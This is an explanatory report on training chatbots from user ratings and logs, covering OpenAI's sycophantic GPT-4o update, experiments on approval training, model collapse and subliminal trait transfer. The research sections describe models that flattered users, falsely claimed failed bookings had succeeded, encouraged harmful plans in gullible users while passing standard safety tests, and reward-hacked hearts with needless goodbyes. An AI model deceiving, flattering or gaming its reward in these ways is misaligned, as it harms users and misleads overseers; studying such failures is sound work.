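OpenAI had one check that didn't depend on users' ratings. Its experts tried the new version themselves, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off.

OpenAI and its employees describe this warning differently. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to continue the conversation and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if those discussions took place outside the formal tests, but the employees describe a much clearer warning.

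OpenAI chose the good results from A/B tests with users over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". By then, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. A sycophancy test would have given the doubters a number to compare with the A/B results, but managers could also have delayed the launch to find out what was bothering the testers.

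### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

OpenAI promised changes in both posts. Its release notes and *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provide some evidence of what followed. The system card covers the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025.

| Promise | Evidence up to August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Kept for GPT-5 |
| Let problems with behaviour or personality block a launch | No published example for a ChatGPT personality update |
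| Give hands-on testers more influence | Outsiders can't check this |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | The release notes mention none |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Partly kept |
| Let users choose between personalities | Kept |
| Use public input on default behaviour | Partly kept: OpenAI revised some Model Spec wording after collecting public input |
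| Give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback | No published details |

Release notes normally cover updates that came out, so the lack of a blocked launch in OpenAI's notes doesn't prove that it broke its promise about blocking launches. The notes do record another rollback in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automatic monitoring had detected more flagged content. This shows better monitoring after a release, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had become stricter about approving releases.

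OpenAI's record on announcements is mixed. In June 2025, it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might reduce sound quality and occasionally produce noises resembling adverts or music. But the release notes for four updates to its everyday "Instant" models between February and May 2026 describe improvements in tone and style and list no limitations. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings because users preferred faster responses, and accidentally shortened it at a third. The release notes cover these changes in an entry dated 4 February.

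GPT-5 is the best evidence of a real change. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, the standard GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

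The scores on the fixed set are less impressive than they look, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a measure of sycophancy. The A/B results are more convincing because they come from a random sample of answers to real users, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it decided which answers were sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, warns that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people without their noticing, but still calls less blatant sycophancy a large improvement in the short term.

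OpenAI later broadened its testing. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update meant to help people in distress, introduced new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance.

OpenAI also continued to learn from users' reactions. GPT-5 in ChatGPT includes a router that sends each query to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness.

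### What became of GPT-4o

The rollback didn't remove sycophancy from ChatGPT. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included the restored version, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because each update combined many changes, so restoring an older personality would also have meant losing GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

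GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but some people missed GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot behaviour, recounts users' complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport with the chatbot and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with it. Within a week of GPT-5's release, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

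In October 2025, Altman announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted that. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI now had a test for sycophancy, but was still under pressure to raise the kind of numbers on which HH had done well.

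On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. If that figure includes free users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity, because they couldn't choose it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people tried to build their own versions before the deadline. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in customised chatbots until 3 April, and it remained in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

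By the time of that announcement, OpenAI faced nearly a dozen lawsuits over GPT-4o, according to *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that the model drove people into delusions or towards suicide. By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related cases in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The wider litigation focuses on GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, which the plaintiffs say OpenAI rushed. The April 2025 update was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain conversations that went on for months before or after it.

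Lawsuits over GPT-4o continued after OpenAI retired the model. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) describes a suit filed on 27 October by the parents of a woman who died the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. They allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help.

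## Does training for user approval produce flattery and manipulation?

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so it's unclear from that case how much of the flattery came from training on ratings. Controlled experiments isolate the effect better. In a live test at Meta, training on users' reactions made a chatbot more cheerful but less helpful by Meta's own measure. In experiments with simulated users, training on approval produced models that lied about bookings and encouraged drug use. The evidence from real products is stronger for flattery than for manipulation.

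### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

The leading assistants of 2023 often gave in to users who were wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five of them in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for the cause in the developers' training data.

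"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

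Truthful answers were also favoured in the data, along with answers that agreed with the user. Perhaps for that reason, when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

An assistant should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both the user's claim and how far each answer endorsed it. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

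| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right. This weakens the explanation that people generally reward flattery. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is worrying for a data flywheel, because real users made those choices. Someone who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend may prefer the answer that says yes.

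The datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so the type of rater may not explain the gap. The judge matched human labels about 92% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so their comparison shows what the data reward but not how training on them would change a model.

### When does training increase agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which training on a reward makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. The old model agrees with probability p. As before, r is the reward and β sets the penalty for departing from the old model. Let m_agree be the average of e^(r/β) over the old model's agreeing answers, and m_correct the same average over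 its corrections. At the exact optimum:

change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Z is the average of e^(r/β) over all the old model's answers. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. If the old model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify.

When β is large, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose the old model agrees 20% of the time and every correction earns 1 point. Of the agreeing answers, 90% are clumsy and earn nothing, while 10% are charming and earn 3 points. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3 points, compared with 1 for corrections.

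| β | m_agree | m_correct | Probability of agreeing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.39 | 58% |

With the same reward, cautious training makes the model slightly less sycophantic, but aggressive training nearly triples its rate of agreement. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect agreement to fall in every row.

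Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to people's comparisons of answers. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correction, they take the log-odds that people choose the agreeing one. If these log-odds average more than zero, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections.

A reward model can favour corrections on average even if most people prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose 60% of people choose the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% choose the correction in the tenth. The log-odds of choosing agreement are about 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. They average −0.09, and the negative value means the reward model favours corrections.

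The theory assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can learn any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. The result about people's choices also assumes that those choices fit the logistic formula behind the reward model. If they don't, the result holds only if the preference for agreement is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

To test the theory, the researchers added false beliefs to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where the reward models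 had favoured agreement, and less often on the rest.

### Meta's "love" reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested user approval as a reward in a real product. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction, but they do this for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use.

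They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The training for all three used a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on love reactions differed.

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

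Each version answered at least a million prompts. Since hearts are rare, the 28% rise means about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many.

The love-trained versions used a more positive tone and more exclamation marks, but their replies were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, so it predicts the annotators' opinion and doesn't directly measure how much the replies helped users. Safety scores also fell.

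The rise in goodbyes was reward hacking. People often add a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the highest love weight began ending conversations unnecessarily, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Rewarding the model for keeping people talking would discourage early goodbyes, but in Pang and colleagues' experiment with BlenderBot, that goal led to more controversial replies.

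The love reward also counted against proper refusals, since users seldom love a refusal. The researchers tried to filter these cases out of the reward model's training data, but this helped only a little, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

The three versions differed only in the love weight, so this test shows more clearly than the GPT-4o case that training on approval caused the changes. Han and colleagues show that a real product became more ingratiating, but they don't report whether it agreed with false claims more often.

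### What models learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied worse behaviour with language models in place of users. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it with KTO on the conversations that got especially good or bad ratings. They did this in four settings:

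- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings:** the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and gave poor ratings if they heard about an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, they enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks.
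- **Politics:** users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found similar problems in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users, called "gameable", reward encouragement to do harm. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't call gameable users gullible.

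This kind of targeting is hard to detect with general tests. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. To detect it, a developer would have to test the model with the kinds of users it had learned to exploit.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. One was to mix in public safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training examples in some runs. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce harmful answers but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it could make a harmful model look safe.

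They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in another version used the rejected conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter often missed this subtler steering. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

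### How much of this applies to real products?

The simulations show that a model can learn to manipulate people when some of them reward it for doing so. They can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose settings where they expected it and wrote the instructions that caused harmful answers to be rewarded. The researchers describe the advice setting as unrealistic, and they didn't repeat the experiment with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

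Some conditions for targeting exist in real products. For example, in a 2026 study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, potentially harmful conversations received above-average ratings. Claude had endorsed some users' elaborate conspiracy theories, and some of those users then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. But the study didn't test whether training on ratings had caused Claude's behaviour.

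Models can also treat users differently without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before the user's question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can add to sycophancy. If users like the resulting answers, a developer that trains on their ratings may strengthen the effect.

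### Would better feedback correct the bias?

One reply is that approval is only a problem when developers measure it badly. They could reward long-term satisfaction, rely on expert ratings, or write explicit rules for the model's behaviour. Some evidence supports each approach, but none reliably solves the problem by itself.

Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because they were linked to lasting use. If a new user's share of love reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Training on love reactions still produced needless goodbyes, so a signal that correlates with long-term use in ordinary logs can become unreliable once a model is trained to elicit it. The researchers suggest using retention or trust as a signal, but warn that retention is much harder to predict from a reply.

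Lasting satisfaction can also hide harm. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had adopted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of these users still held the beliefs at the end of the conversation. A survey a month later might count them as satisfied.

A different approach is to collect feedback after people see the result of the advice. *RLHS* (2025) describes such a method for chatbots that advise customers. A real or simulated user acts on the advice, for example by buying a product. A language model then simulates the outcome, and the user sees it before rating the conversation. The researchers trained open models this way. The method should reduce the reward for false promises about a product, provided the simulated outcomes are realistic.

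The main reward for Meta's character models comes from trained annotators. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long tests. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so their choices could also favour flattery. Meta checks separately whether replies win comparisons because of emojis, length or stock phrases. Trained annotators can correct sycophancy only if they are asked to look for it and know enough to spot a false claim.

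Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer more likely to distort a user's beliefs or replace their judgement.

Marking instructions can even introduce a bias toward agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness. Its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with instructions for 20 values and, separately, with instructions for their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original values and 36.9% with the opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to cause the problem, though, and 20 randomly chosen values had no consistent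 effect.

A rule that names the fault seems to work better, since GPT-5, which OpenAI trained against sycophancy, showed much less of it than GPT-4o.

### Remedies that still need testing

Other proposals would change the reward or the data behind it:

- **Penalise agreement with false beliefs.** Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement: β log(m_agree/m_correct), or 0.86 points in the last row of the example above. They haven't tested it in training, although they cite an earlier experiment in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which a model might learn to fool.
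- **Reward love only when an answer is helpful.** Han and colleagues suggest this instead of adding the two scores together. They expect it to allow goodbyes when a conversation is really over. So far, the only remedy for the goodbyes that they have tested is a lower weight on love reactions.
- **Rebalance the preference data.** Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking whether people favour agreement in the cases where the user needs correcting, and adjusting the weight of those examples before training.
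- **Have different people write the prompts and judge the answers.** Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they share the mistakes in those prompts. They haven't tested this either. If they are right, users' ratings are an especially risky reward, because the person who rates an answer is nearly always the one who asked the question.

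## What happens when a model's own text returns through the logs?

A model wrote one side of every logged conversation, so a developer that trains on its logs may be training the next version on an earlier version's text. This can pass on good answers, but also errors and odd habits. If model-written text replaces human writing over many generations, the models can become less accurate and their output less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

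### Four routes into the training data

A model's own text reaches later versions most directly through the assistant's half of the log. In the bookkeeper's chat, that half contains both the faulty formula for working days and the corrected one, and the developer may train on either.

Model text also enters the logs through users' messages. People paste in emails, essays and code that a chatbot wrote, and some "users" are programs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) removed 97,809 conversations from WildChat, more than a tenth of the collection, because each began with the same words as many others. Most came from apps using the site as a free source of answers.

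Text can also return by a third route, through the files that coding agents edit. The assistant that repaired the charity's receipt script left its code in the charity's files. If the programmer asks for a new feature next month, the assistant reads that code as part of the prompt, and the log records it there. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that repeatedly process their own output, and it distinguishes this from model collapse because reading text doesn't change a model's weights. The old code affects a later version only if the developer trains on it.

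Finally, people post chatbots' answers online, where developers collect text for the first stage of training. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that people or institutions select which of this text persists. Developers can collect it without using the chat logs, so opting out of training on chats doesn't prevent its use.

Developers can easily identify the assistant's half of a log because it is labelled, but pasted, saved and posted text usually has no label. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting model-written training data, notes that the studies of collapse it reviews offer no way to judge an unlabelled collection.

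### Which words does the model learn to write?

In supervised fine-tuning, developers often exclude the prompt from the loss, so the model reads the prompt without learning to reproduce it. For example, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss only on the assistant's tokens. With that setting, half of a training conversation can be human writing even though every word the model learns to write came from a model.

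| Use of the log | Whose words the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Imitate logged answers | The earlier model's |
| Imitate whole conversations | Both sides' |
| Answer logged prompts afresh and reward the best answers | The current model's |
| Favour one logged answer over another with DPO | The earlier model's |
| Pair logged prompts with answers by contractors, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT | The contractors' |
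| Imitate users' messages, as Hancock and colleagues' chatbot did | The users', plus anything they pasted |

The choice can affect quality, as it did when Hancock and colleagues' chatbot also trained on its own replies and became less accurate.

If a developer uses logged answers only to train a reward model, the chatbot isn't trained to write those answers itself. They still influence it indirectly, because the reward model may later give similar answers high scores.

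### Model collapse in a bell curve

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of collapse. At first, a model loses information about rare cases. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

Researchers identify limited samples as the main reason models lose rare information when they train on earlier models' output. Suppose one conversation in 100 concerns an obscure tax rule. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of containing none about the rule. A model that learns only from a sample without the rule can't learn it, and neither can later models that learn only from that model's output.

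A bell curve shows the loss of variety. Start with a curve whose variance, a measure of spread, is 1. Draw 100 values from it, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 values from the new curve, and repeat. Values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one. If we calculate the variance by dividing by 100, it therefore comes out 1% too low on average, and the errors compound:

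expected variance after n generations = 0.99ⁿ

After 50 generations, an average of about 61% of the original variance remains. Half of all runs keep less than about 36%, but a few that end with unusually high variance raise the average.

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead. The average variance across runs then stays at 1, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 0.60 after 50 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the loop runs forever with a fixed sample size.

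Now let a share f of each sample come from the original curve. If we ignore changes in the average, the expected variance v settles where:

v = 0.99[(1 − f)v + f]

v = 0.99f / (0.01 + 0.99f)

| Fresh share of each sample | Variance in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

A small amount of fresh data prevents collapse, and the first few percent help most. But if 10% of the data is supposed to be fresh human text and half of that is pasted model text, the variance settles at 83% instead of 91%.

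In practice, the average also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from the last. With 10% fresh data, including this drift raises the long-run variance to about 95%, because the gap between fresh and recycled values adds some spread. The drift also leaves the curve slightly off-centre.

### The same loop with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model continue each block. Each later generation trained on the previous one's continuations. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled text about architecture, and the ninth generation after it listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

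In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Performance fell only slightly, as one would expect from the bell curve.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider the popular view of collapse exaggerated. They point out that when Shumailov and colleagues tested their models on real text, the error rose at first but then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The 28 earlier papers they reviewed contained eight definitions of collapse, ranging from any increase in error to a complete loss of variety, so two researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse.

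Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the bell-curve proof. Its fitted curves move ever further from the original because their average wanders. The shrinking variance adds only a limited amount to the distance. The researchers still regard the loss of rare cases as a serious threat.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

In many experiments on model collapse, researchers discard the old data at each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that training data more often accumulate. They trained a series of small language models (9 million to 125 million weights) on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection as large as the original, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch.

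When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on the original kind of story rose with each generation. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on equally large collections of only new stories still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the original data rather than the value of human writing.

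Gerstgrasser and colleagues also studied a much simpler linear model, in which they could calculate the error. If new data replace old data, every generation adds as much error as fitting the first dataset did. If data accumulate, the i-th generation adds at most 1/i² of that amount, because its mistakes affect a shrinking share of the data. The total then never exceeds about 1.64 times the error from the first dataset.

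| Training data | Error after n generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, fixed amount | n | 50 |
| Latest model's output, growing amount | about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | about 4.5 |
| Original data plus all later output | at most 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | at most 1.63 |

Recycled text can do harm even when the error is limited. In the same study, image generators slowly got worse even when data accumulated, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), mixing in model-written data is safe only while its share stays below a limit that depends on the task.

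Newer theory supports a middle position. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a paper about collapse in coding models, cites a proof that a model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if every generation trains on some real data, though the model could still permanently lose some quality. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of learners can settle on well-structured data instead of degrading, but the networks it studies are far simpler than a chatbot.

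### How well does the theory fit chat logs?

Users bring new questions every day, so chat logs aren't a closed loop. When a tax rule changes, people ask about it before any model has written about it. Their corrections also add information, as when the bookkeeper said the result was one day too high. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports earlier findings that adding new real data in each training round prevents collapse. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of people's real interactions with models to become more valuable as model text fills the web.

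New prompts may not stop a model from getting worse, though. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, each generation of language models received human-written passages as prompts but still got worse, because it learned from the previous generation's continuations. The test was harsher than ordinary training on conversation logs because it reused the same passages every time and generated text with a method that favoured the most probable continuations. Still, it shows that varied questions don't guarantee varied answers. Similarly, a correction helps only if the developer's training method uses it.

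The weights each version starts from may also matter. *SIGMA* (2026) compares restarting from the same base model every time with training each generation from the last one's weights, since inheriting weights could magnify small changes. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer uses the second approach. Developers also choose which outputs to keep, which can slow or speed up the narrowing.

A commercial chatbot is unlikely to collapse completely while its developer keeps the original training data and adds new human text. A gradual loss of rare cases is more plausible, and average test scores could easily hide it. The harm may also be uneven. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites research in which feedback loops damaged the representation of minority groups most.

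### How goblins spread between versions of ChatGPT

Recycled text can also make a verbal habit more common. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. OpenAI noticed because users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked to include both words in a check of its verbal habits.

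The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced many of them to "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

During training, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same tasks without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

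OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward led the model to mention goblins more often in answers it wrote during training, and some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex.

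The case confirms that a habit can spread between versions, and recycled text is probably part of the reason. But the text OpenAI mentions came from training exercises, so the case doesn't show that goblins returned through users' chats. OpenAI also hasn't published a test that separates the effects of the recycled examples and the reward. A developer that fine-tuned on logged answers could create the same loop, particularly if users liked the goblins at first.

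### Can a trait pass through unrelated data?

A word filter can find goblins. It can't find a trait that passes through text with no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the experiment:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers.
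3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, without mentioning cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Student models sometimes chose cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the smaller, open Qwen2.5-7B.

One explanation is that a change in a model's favourite animal also slightly changes which numbers it tends to write. A student with the same starting weights can learn to write numbers the same way by changing its weights in a similar direction, and so pick up the preference too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested part of this idea by replacing the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number occurred as often as before. This preserved 40% to 92%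 of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% with an empty system prompt. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter the researchers trained, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

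Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, which *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued was impossible. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

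Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait lasts over several generations of models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and used each to start a chain. Every later model began as a fresh copy of the original and trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. When asked to choose an animal, the three starting models always mentioned owls, which the original model never did. Their first students mentioned owls 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation did so 21.1% of the time.

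With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls either, but measurements inside the models still detected the change. A developer could therefore test a model in the wrong setting and miss an inherited trait. These chains don't show how often that would happen. The researchers chose two of the three partly because their starting models produced plenty of usable numbers, and they tested only one preference, a harmless one.

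The effect is strongest when the models share a base model, as successive versions of a chatbot often do. Unlike the data in these experiments, however, ordinary logs mix many subjects with text from many people, and a real model's traits are usually less extreme than an obsession with owls. Vo and colleagues say it is an open question whether such a signal survives that mixture.

### Do users' ideas become more alike?

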